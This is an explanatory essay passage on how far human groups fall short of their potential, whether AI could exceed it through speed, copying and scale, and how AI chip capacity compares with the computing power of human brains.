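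Some failures persist even when nobody opposes fixing them. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes systems that leave easy improvements undone because nobody inside them can gain by acting alone. Academic publishing works somewhat like this. A young researcher who sends her best paper to a new and better-run journal gives up the prestige that universities look for when they hire. A university that ignored prestige would look worse to funders and students. So nobody might move first, even if everyone agreed that the new journal was better.

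One of Yudkowsky's examples is intravenous feeding for babies who can't digest food. The standard American product used fat from soybean oil, which can damage the babies' livers. The US regulator did not approve a fish-oil product until 2018, although it was already on sale in Europe and doctors in Boston had reported good results with it years earlier.

The book explains well how such failures can last, but it is less useful for estimating how common they are, because Yudkowsky chose his examples for being failures. Many other neglected treatments looked promising to a few doctors but turned out not to work, and a regulator that had approved them all quickly would have done harm.

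### Unused talent

People also achieve less than they could because many of the most able never get to do the work they would be best at. In a 2019 study, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues matched 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children whose parents were in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the difference in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

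Bell and colleagues think exposure explains much of the rest. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and tended to work in the same fields as the inventors around them. If women, minorities and children from less wealthy families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, America would have about four times as many inventors. Bell and colleagues call these missing inventors "lost Einsteins".

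Four times as many inventors would probably not make four times as many important discoveries, since some would have the same ideas and people find the easiest ideas first. On the other hand, the study covers only one rich country. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared people who, as teenagers, had earned the same scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries. This is particularly strong evidence of wasted talent, because these people had already demonstrated their ability at the contest.

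In 2019, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst and colleagues estimated the effect of a similar loss of talent on the whole American economy. White men made up 94% of the country's doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. The researchers assumed that talent for each occupation is spread equally across groups, so differences in who does which job reflect discrimination, unequal schooling or social norms. On this assumption, better use of talent explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in output per person over those 50 years.

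American output per person grew roughly 2.7-fold in that time, so the estimate implies that output in 2010 was about 20–50% higher than it would have been under the barriers of 1960. The range is wide because it depends on how much people's talents differ and why they chose their jobs, neither of which the authors could observe directly.

### Two gaps that narrowed

Smallpox killed perhaps two million people in 1967, although Edward Jenner had shown how to vaccinate against it in 1796. The World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted eradication as a goal in 1959, but gave it little money and mostly relied on governments to vaccinate as many of their people as possible. In 1967 it set up a programme with its own budget and staff. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both donated large amounts of vaccine, and laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands checked its quality.

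The most important change was in how health workers used the vaccine. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for everyone, so he traced each case and vaccinated only the people nearby. The outbreak stopped, and the WHO adopted this method widely, so finding cases quickly mattered more than the total number of vaccinations. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. The whole campaign cost about $300 million.

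Better tools also helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived hot weather, and a new forked needle needed only a quarter as much vaccine per person. Potential performance holds tools fixed, so not all of the improvement counts as closing the gap. But much of the world could probably have used Foege's method decades earlier, because it required only vaccine, record-keeping and people willing to report cases.

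Timothy Gowers's Polymath Project, a 2009 blog collaboration, changed how people were organised even more clearly, because its tools were ordinary blog comments. Mathematicians normally work alone or with a few colleagues and publish only when they have finished. Gowers asked people to post each small idea at once, even if it might be wrong, and not to work on parts of the problem in private. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments. They published the resulting proof under a shared name, which gave them less reason to hold ideas back.

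In a later Polymath project, the crowd was very quick at improving ideas, but both of the main new ideas came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group improved his method and lowered that limit to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different approach that lowered it to 600, and a second Polymath group reduced it to 246. Several other Polymath projects stalled without a result.

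### Conflict that helps

An ideally organised humanity might still include some disagreement or competition. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their arguments. In their view, people are lazy and biased when they defend their own views but fairly demanding when somebody else tries to convince them, so they reason better in an argument than alone.

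Their best evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six.

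If each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone, the chance that at least one of five or six people would do so is about 40%. So these groups did much better than they could have by following their best member.

But disagreement did not help the groups that Stasser and Titus studied. In some groups, the experimenters arranged the facts so that two members would lean towards B and the other two towards C. These groups chose A slightly less often than groups that mostly leaned towards B, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who has solved the card puzzle can show the others why the answer is right. But in the student election, the two camps were arguing for different wrong answers, and neither had any reason to mention A's good points.

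Attempts to create useful disagreement have had mixed results. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups with a habit of critical thinking outperformed groups that valued consensus. In another experiment, each member had to argue for a different candidate. The groups brought up more facts that not everyone knew, but their decisions were no better. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction, which could make those decisions harder to carry out.

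Competition can also speed up discovery while the secrecy and ownership rights that come with it slow down later work. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome faster than the public project. The public scientists responded by moving their deadline from 2005 to 2003, and met it. But the economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's temporary legal control over some genes reduced subsequent research and product development on them by 20–30%.

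An ideal organiser would therefore want to keep some kinds of conflict. Two laboratories that race to the same result waste effort if the method is certain to work, but they usefully check each other if it isn't. Removing all rivalry could lower humanity's performance on some tasks, so a humanity without conflict might still fall short of its potential.

### Has anyone measured the whole gap?

Nobody has measured how far humanity as a whole falls short of its potential. The closest attempts cover small groups doing a single kind of task, and even there researchers define potential differently. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt calculated a group's potential from the decisions its members would have made before any discussion. This figure is low by design in a hidden profile, a task where members must pool their facts to identify the best option, so a group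 that shares its facts can exceed it. The same group would score far higher if it were organised as well as possible.

The largest estimates of the shortfall come from economics. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow calculated in 2009 that if China and India had divided capital and labour among their factories as efficiently as the United States, manufacturing productivity would have been 30–50% higher in China and 40–60% higher in India. In 2011, Michael Clemens reviewed studies that put the gain from removing all barriers to migration at roughly 50–150% of world output. The migration estimates depend on moving enormous numbers of people without damaging the institutions that make rich countries productive, which nobody has tried. Output is also a poor measure of capability, because a world twice as rich might be no closer to proving a particular theorem.

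Multiplying these estimates together would be wrong, because they partly count the same people and because the losses interact. A woman whom discrimination kept out of engineering in 1960 could be both a misallocated worker and a lost inventor. If a team works at 80% of full effort and has a 50% chance of choosing the right plan, it might achieve 40% of its potential on average. But if a different step is delaying the project, extra effort may add nothing, and if the plan is harmful, the team would do better to work less.

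For some tasks, we can still estimate a minimum gap between what people achieved and what they could have achieved, by measuring how much they later improved by reorganising with the same tools. By this measure, the gap was very large for smallpox in 1966. It is probably much smaller in an industry such as chipmaking, where rival firms have spent decades looking for better ways to organise the work. An AI that outperforms people at a task is therefore more likely to have exceeded their potential if they had already competed hard to organise the task well, and less likely if they were a committee whose members had never shared what they knew.

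## Could an AI do what no organisation of people could?

Better organisation could recover much of what human groups now lose, but it can't make neurons fire faster or copy one person's memory into another's head. If an AI ever exceeds humanity's potential performance, limits like these will probably be the reason. They matter less the more a well-organised group can make up for them with ordinary computing tools, such as databases, search engines and simulations.

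### Speed, size and evolution

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives three reasons to expect that AI can become much more capable than people. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, could be several orders of magnitude larger than a human brain, whose size is limited by the skull. Evolution has had little time to adapt brains to skills that became important only recently, such as mathematical reasoning.

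Signal speed is a poor guide to thinking speed. A mind that ran four million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in eight seconds, but a language model that writes 100 words a second is only about 40 times as fast as someone speaking, because its chips perform an enormous number of operations for each word.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than ours on 2025 hardware, even if a computer needs a thousand steps in a row to capture the effect of one neural signal. Dividing Ngo's figure by a thousand to allow for this still leaves a factor of 4,000.

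A group can't match an AI's faster thinking by adding members if the steps have to come in order, as Amdahl's law implies. If a proof takes one mathematician ten years of such steps, a thousand mathematicians would still need ten years, while an AI that thought 1,000 times as fast would need less than four days. Ordinary computers help only with steps that somebody already knows how to program.

But faster thinking doesn't speed up everything else. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which AI researchers' brains run 1,000 times faster. Its guess is that their field might progress only 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

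Being larger than a human brain would give an AI less of an advantage over an organised group than over one person, because 10,000 people already have 10,000 brains between them. Size matters only if one tightly connected network can do things that many separate brains can't. An AI's connections could certainly be better than those between people. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cross a brain. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in that time, so a network spread across several cities could have delays as short as those in a single brain, whereas people in the same room have to take turns to speak. But a larger network wouldn't necessarily be more capable, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours.

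The argument from evolution suggests that people are specialists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questions whether humans are truly general. Tools make up for some of our weaknesses. We are bad at long multiplication, for example, but we have calculators. No ordinary tool makes up for our weakness at finding proofs, so even well-organised people may fall far short of what is possible in mathematics.

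### Memory, copying and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger and more exact memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying, and the sharing of experience. They argue that all six grow as computers become more powerful.

Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Ten thousand people could read 10,000 books in a week, but each of them would know only one. To find every place where two books contradict each other, they would have to compare about 50 million pairs, or 5,000 per person. At one pair a day, that would take almost 14 years. A search engine would help a great deal if the readers knew which words to look for, but two passages can contradict each other without sharing any words.

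Limited communication may also have benefits. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have had to form deep models and useful abstractions because they can exchange so little information. Machines might never need to form their own, but language models seem to pick up many of ours from text, so it is unclear how much the lack of this pressure holds them back.

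The AI researcher François Chollet thinks people can get most of AI's advantages from tools. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that unlimited working memory and perfect recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

This is true of storage, but Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the main limit is how many variables a person can consider together. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can think about the relationships between only about seven at a time, and a pattern that involves all 500 may not show up in any group of seven. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another, and biologists with supercomputers had tried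 to predict such shapes for decades before AlphaFold.

AlphaFold is good evidence that people can't see such patterns for themselves, but weaker evidence about humanity's potential, because a team of people wrote it. Genewein and colleagues' benchmark rules out building a superintelligence first, but people could presumably still write more specialised programs. To exceed humanity's potential, an AI would have to beat people using any such program they could write in the time allowed. People limited to the computers of 2010 might or might not have been able to write something like AlphaFold.

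Organisations have a harder time making up for their inability to copy people. A country can train 1,000 more surgeons at once, and given enough years it can do the same for any skill that many people can learn. But it can't train 1,000 copies of its best surgeon, let alone of a mathematician whose talent appears once in a generation. A company can copy its best AI model, including everything the model has learned, as soon as it has the computers to run the copies.

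An AI can move from one machine to another. People can partly match this because organisations outlive their members, but organisations still lose knowledge when experienced workers leave. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes extremely smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Its methods consist of many small tricks spread among its employees, who may not realise they are using them, so neither a blueprint nor a few former employees could pass the methods on.

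The difference between AI and people is largest in how they share what they have learned. Speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, holds 16 trillion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Conveying that much by speech would take almost 13,000 years, while two computers with a 100-gigabit connection could transfer it in under three minutes. People don't need to exchange everything they know, and a good summary can save years of talking, though some knowledge may be lost when it is summarised.

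Smith suspects that this puts whole areas of science out of reach of human groups. He uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that are too diffuse for one person to notice or for several people to explain to one another. Language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little progress, and then language models learned to converse from examples. Economies or turbulent air might have similar regularities. If so, an AI could exceed humanity's potential in those fields without being cleverer than a person in the usual sense. But we can infer little from the case of language alone about how common such laws are.

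### Could people carry out the same computations?

The physicist David Deutsch raises a more fundamental objection. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind could. In his view, an AI could differ from us only in speed and memory, and technology can give us more of both.

Bostrom raises the related point that people can solve every problem a computer can, because with enough time and paper they can work through any program by hand. He makes this point in a note to his book, which the readers in *Superintelligence 5* discussed.

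Running a large language model by hand would take one person an enormous amount of time, but eight billion people could do it surprisingly quickly. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for each word needs about two trillion operations per word, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. That is 250 operations for each person on Earth. At ten seconds per operation, humanity could produce a word every 42 minutes.

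However, one of the readers objected that people make too many mistakes to imitate a computer at all. Another replied that they could arrange the work to withstand errors. If everyone gets 5% of operations wrong at random, and 33 people do each operation and take the majority answer, they would make less than one mistake in every ten words. But each word would then take 23 hours, and a 10,000-word answer would take 26 years, not counting time for sleep or for passing numbers from one person to the next.

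A smaller group of 30,000 experts, working by hand without mistakes, would need 21 years to produce the first word, about twice the ten-year limit in Genewein and colleagues' benchmark.

In practice, people who knew which program to run would use a computer for this. The fastest supercomputer of 2010 could perform two trillion operations in under a thousandth of a second. The hard part is finding the program. One reader imagined giving an incredibly fast computer to a monkey, which would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the machine to get them. People are much better programmers than monkeys, but they can't try all of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long.

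A good method can also save so much time that it hardly matters whether its inventor is called faster or cleverer. Finding duplicates in a list of a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the list first reduces that to about 20 million. Somebody who didn't know how to sort would need about 25,000 times as much computing power to finish in the same time.

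Deutsch's claim about understanding is more plausible than the claim that people could make every discovery themselves in a reasonable time. MIRI gives the example of somebody in 1517 who is shown the design of an air conditioner and doesn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Deutsch could fairly reply that a patient teacher could have explained it. So people may eventually be able to understand whatever an AI discovers, but this doesn't mean they could have discovered it within ten years, and humanity's potential performance includes a time limit.

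### Competing with a civilisation

Chollet had made a different argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which MIRI quotes at length. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in our books, tools, science and institutions, so a brilliant person who grew up without them would achieve little. Civilisation as a whole may one day build an AI more intelligent than any single person, but Chollet thought that such an AI could not build its own successor alone, any more than one of us could.

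A civilisation is a much stronger competitor than a person. But an AI doesn't have to start from nothing, because it can learn from the same books and use the same tools as people do. Many copies of it can also run at once, and together they might resemble a civilisation more than an individual.

In some fields, AI doesn't need what people have already learned. MIRI's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with only the rules of the board game Go and practised against itself. Within three days it played far better than any person, although people had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries.

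Go is a better test of humanity's potential than chess. By 2010, ordinary computers could beat anyone at chess, so a group that used one would have played at its level. Go programs were still weaker than professional players, who had competed hard for generations and so were less likely to be missing some easy improvement.

Much of the program's advantage probably comes from pooling the experience of all its games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. Ten thousand pairs of people, each pair playing one game a day, could play as many in about 16 months. But each person would have played only 490 of them, and no one could combine everything the 20,000 players had learned.

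MIRI sees no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to reason well about the world. But the difference in feedback seems important. A Go program can play a whole game in seconds and get a certain result, while a doctor who tries a new treatment may wait years to find out whether it worked.

MIRI also uses Kasparov's 1999 victory over the World team to argue that brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. This is weaker evidence, because the team lost partly through poor organisation, which it could have fixed without faster communication.

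In his 2026 posts, Chollet also claims that intelligence can't go far beyond that of the smartest people. He defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. Such a ratio has an upper limit, so he compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. One reader of Ngo's essay similarly argued that humans are already near optimal on many tasks.

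Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, people could still fall far short of the best possible performance. Two students who learn equally efficiently won't be equally skilled if one has practised a thousand times as long. His argument about humanity's potential holds only if tools can supply everything else machines have more of, but notebooks and databases can't give anyone the experience of playing 4.9 million games.

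### Tasks on which nobody could do much better

An AI can exceed humanity's potential on a task only if something could. Let $C(x)$ be the best score on task $x$ that any system could get, given the laws of physics and the information available. With $M(x)$ as humanity's potential performance, the room above it is:

$$C(x) - M(x)$$

An AI has no room to outperform people at noughts and crosses, since any careful adult can already play it perfectly. There is also almost no room in predicting the tosses of a fair coin, because neither people nor an AI can do better than guess.

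Some problems may have no better method than search. If a lock has a random 20-digit code and gives no hints, opening it takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. An AI could only try codes faster, and so could people with equally fast machines. But it is hard to know which practical problems are like this. Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns is hard in the worst case, but programs regularly do it.

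In his 2017 essay, Chollet appealed to a more sweeping limit, the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. MIRI replies that we don't face all possible problems equally often. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would give us no reason to expect another head rather than a tail, but in the real world they would be a very good reason to expect another head.

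Chaotic systems set a firmer limit, because tiny errors in measuring them grow quickly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, since 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. An AI that reasoned perfectly from the existing measurements could remove only the errors that come from today's forecasting methods. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who described the "butterfly effect", as concluding that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

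Politics may be similar. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance causes most of the remaining error.

Results so far fit this prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast but not clearly better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

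Prediction markets allow a comparison with a much larger group, since their prices combine the judgements of many people who lose money when they are wrong. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, which the test had shown them. None did reliably better after correcting for the number of forecasters.

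That allowance makes a small advantage hard to detect, and AI systems may also be among the traders who set the prices. No one can yet tell whether AI's current level is a ceiling or a stage it will pass. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that AI should level off near the best people if those people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, and pull far ahead if they aren't.

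Genewein and colleagues' list of limits on any superintelligence also includes the speed of light, the energy needed for computation, and the logical problems that no program can solve. Most of these limits are too far beyond what humanity can do to stop AI from overtaking us. At room temperature, for example, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that used 20 watts, about as much as a brain, could erase up to seven billion trillion bits a second. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to work out from such limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing.

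### Which tasks leave room?

AI probably has the most room to exceed humanity's potential on tasks that involve long chains of reasoning and have answers that are quick to check, such as mathematics and programming. A fast AI can try a step, find the mistake and try again millions of times, whereas a larger group of people can only try more routes at the same slow pace. AI also has a lot of room on tasks it can practise in an accurate simulation, such as Go and perhaps chip design, because copies of the AI can pool their experience.

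AI has less room to outperform people on tasks where the main limit is missing information rather than reasoning ability. Smith's example is choosing a restaurant. Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, may be no better than other thoughtful people at choosing where to have lunch, and a superintelligence might not be much better either.

Even a little room for improvement can be valuable. Suppose the best possible forecaster would be right about the direction of a share price 51% of the time, and a well-organised group of people is right 50% of the time. The difference would be hard to notice on any one day, but over 10,000 even bets of $100 each, the forecaster would expect to win $20,000, while the group would expect to break even.

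Experimental science is harder to classify because it mixes thinking with waiting. Suppose a project takes three years because it needs 12 rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months of experiments. An AI that thought instantly would still need two years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only four rounds, it would finish in eight months. A well-organised group could compete by running all 12 rounds of experiments at once in different laboratories, but only if it could plan each round without the results of the others.

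In drug development, an AI might find a promising molecule that no group of chemists would have found in ten years, because there are far too many candidates for people to consider. It might also predict some side effects from patterns that nobody could explain. But as a reader in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out, even a superintelligent drug developer would at first have to give people the drug and follow them for years to learn its long-term effects. It could skip that wait only if it could simulate the human body accurately enough, and learning to do that would take experiments.

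## How much thinking can AI supply compared with eight billion people?

An AI that reasons about as well as a person could do more thinking than all of humanity if companies ran enough copies of it. How close we are to that depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain and how much the world's AI chips can supply. Analysts know the number of chips fairly well, but their estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

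### How much computing matches a brain?

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does.

His main method is to count the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reproduce them all.

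Another method starts with the computing power needed to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. He also used physics to estimate an upper limit. Erasing information takes energy, so a 20-watt brain probably can't do the equivalent of much more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second.

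Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates also assume that the right software exists, and it may be very hard to write.

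### The world's chips, measured in brains

Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI trends, measures the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, about as many as two brains by Carlsmith's central figure.

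Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Together these could do 4 × 10²² operations a second, equal to 40 million human brains, or 0.5% of humanity.

Capacity has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a 2.6-fold increase in a year. If the world's stock grows by that factor during 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implied a similar figure in 2025, when it predicted that a stock of 10 million would grow 2.25-fold a year. Another two years of 2.6-fold growth would bring the stock to about 350 million by the end of 2028.

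The table shows the chips' peak speed as a percentage of humanity's, for Carlsmith's central figure and both ends of his plausible range:

| FLOP/s per brain | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50% | 130% | 880% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.005% | 0.013% | 0.09% |

AI chips may already do more arithmetic than all human brains, or they may do less than a five-thousandth as much, depending on which of the three figures is right. This disagreement has a smaller effect on when AI would match humanity, because AI capacity is growing quickly. If the chips' total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match humanity's in about mid-2031 by the central figure and in about 2036 by the highest.

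Electricity might be a constraint. Matching humanity at the central figure would take four billion H100s. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 5.6 terawatts, while the world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average. Eight billion brains use 0.16 terawatts. But leading chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If that continues, chips released in 2031 could match humanity using roughly 0.3 terawatts, which is still several times what all AI data centres could draw in late 2025.

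These figures overstate the computation available to AI, because they use peak speeds and include chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI roughly estimates that only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Carlsmith also warns that arithmetic speed is often not what limits a computer. A chip may spend most of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

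Epoch AI publishes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Forecasts based only on raw computing capacity may therefore understate how fast AI's useful capacity is growing.

### Counting copies

One can avoid the uncertainty about brains by counting how many copies of an AI model the chips could run. If the chips have a combined peak speed of $F$ and achieve a fraction $u$ of it in practice, and each copy writes $r$ words a second at a cost of $c$ operations per word, the number of copies is:

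$$N = \frac{uF}{cr}$$

The stock of chips projected for the end of 2026 gives an $F$ of about 10²³. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every word needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per word. Suppose the chips run at 10% of their peak speed because of delays in getting data from memory, and each copy of the model writes 10 words a second. The world could run about 500 million copies, which would write a total of five billion words a second. Humanity produces about 1.5 billion words a second if everyone speaks 16,000 words a day.

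A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so 500 million copies would work as many hours as 2.1 billion full-time employees.

This count is hardly more reliable than the one based on brains. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each word. If a model used a tenth of them, the same chips could run five billion copies. But models often write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote 50 words of reasoning for each word of its answer, the five billion copies would produce only about 100 million words of answers a second, far fewer than people speak.

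Each copy in the original example uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a brain. So either a copy does much less thinking per second than a person, or a computer could match a person with much less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting copies hides this uncertainty about brains without resolving it.

The world's AI chips also don't all run chatbots and agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the largest AI developers that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the chips then running. OpenAI, the largest of the five, used about half of its share for research and training. If the others did the same, only about a fifth of the world's chips were running these companies' models for users. Counting only those chips would reduce the 500 million copies to about 100 million.

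Many of the remaining chips run smaller developers' models or select the posts and advertisements people see on sites such as Instagram. Whether selecting posts and advertisements counts as thinking is debatable, but it can't replace most of the thinking people do.

### How fast is AI's share growing?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. A factor of 2.5 comes from having more chips to run models on, and a factor of 10 from running models of the same ability more efficiently.

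Their evidence for the factor of 10 is mostly falling prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04 per million.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI's research effort is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, at roughly 2,400% a year compared with 4%. These growth rates don't show how much research AI does today, but they suggest that AI would overtake humanity abruptly. At those rates, if AI's research effort equalled humanity's at the end of some year, it would have been only about 4% as large as humanity's a year earlier and would be about 25 times as large a year later.

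The 25-fold figure may be too high, because prices can also fall when companies compete harder or accept lower profits. Genewein and colleagues make this point and estimate that efficiency itself improves about threefold a year, which they call conservative. With 2.5 times as many chips each year, AI's research effort would then grow 7.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress in training to slow over the next decade, as the largest training runs reach the limits of available power. But they leave out several things that would speed up growth, such as better ways of using a trained model.

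Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation for effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, the world could in ten years run ten billion copies of an AI for each copy it can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

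They say that each of these factors is uncertain and that the true rate could be much higher or lower, and small differences compound over ten years. Replacing their hardware figures with Epoch AI's recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year lowers the annual factor to 7.8 and the ten-year total to about 800 million. Keeping their hardware figures but assuming that algorithms improve sixfold a year, as one of the studies they cite estimates, raises the total to about 30 trillion.

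Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. Epoch AI expects AI companies to be investing at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about as large as today's world economy within five years. Growth in hardware has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

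A factor of 10¹⁰ by 2036 therefore seems unlikely unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, or algorithms improve faster than Genewein and colleagues assume. But they show that the conclusion doesn't require the full factor of 10¹⁰. Even if spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would cut the cost of running a given AI about fourfold a year, or about a million-fold in ten years. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000.

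Genewein and colleagues point out that companies could use these savings for research or larger models instead of running more copies. If most useful work in 2036 required models that took 1,000 times as much compute to run as today's, a 10¹⁰-fold increase in effective compute would support only ten million times as many copies.

### What would the extra thinking achieve?

The most basic objection to all these totals is that counting operations does not measure ability. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it sets for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

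Genewein and colleagues accept that nobody knows how effective compute will translate into ability. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, then tenfold growth in compute each year produces only one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially too. Past trends have predicted the effect of more compute quite well over limited ranges, though some have broken down.

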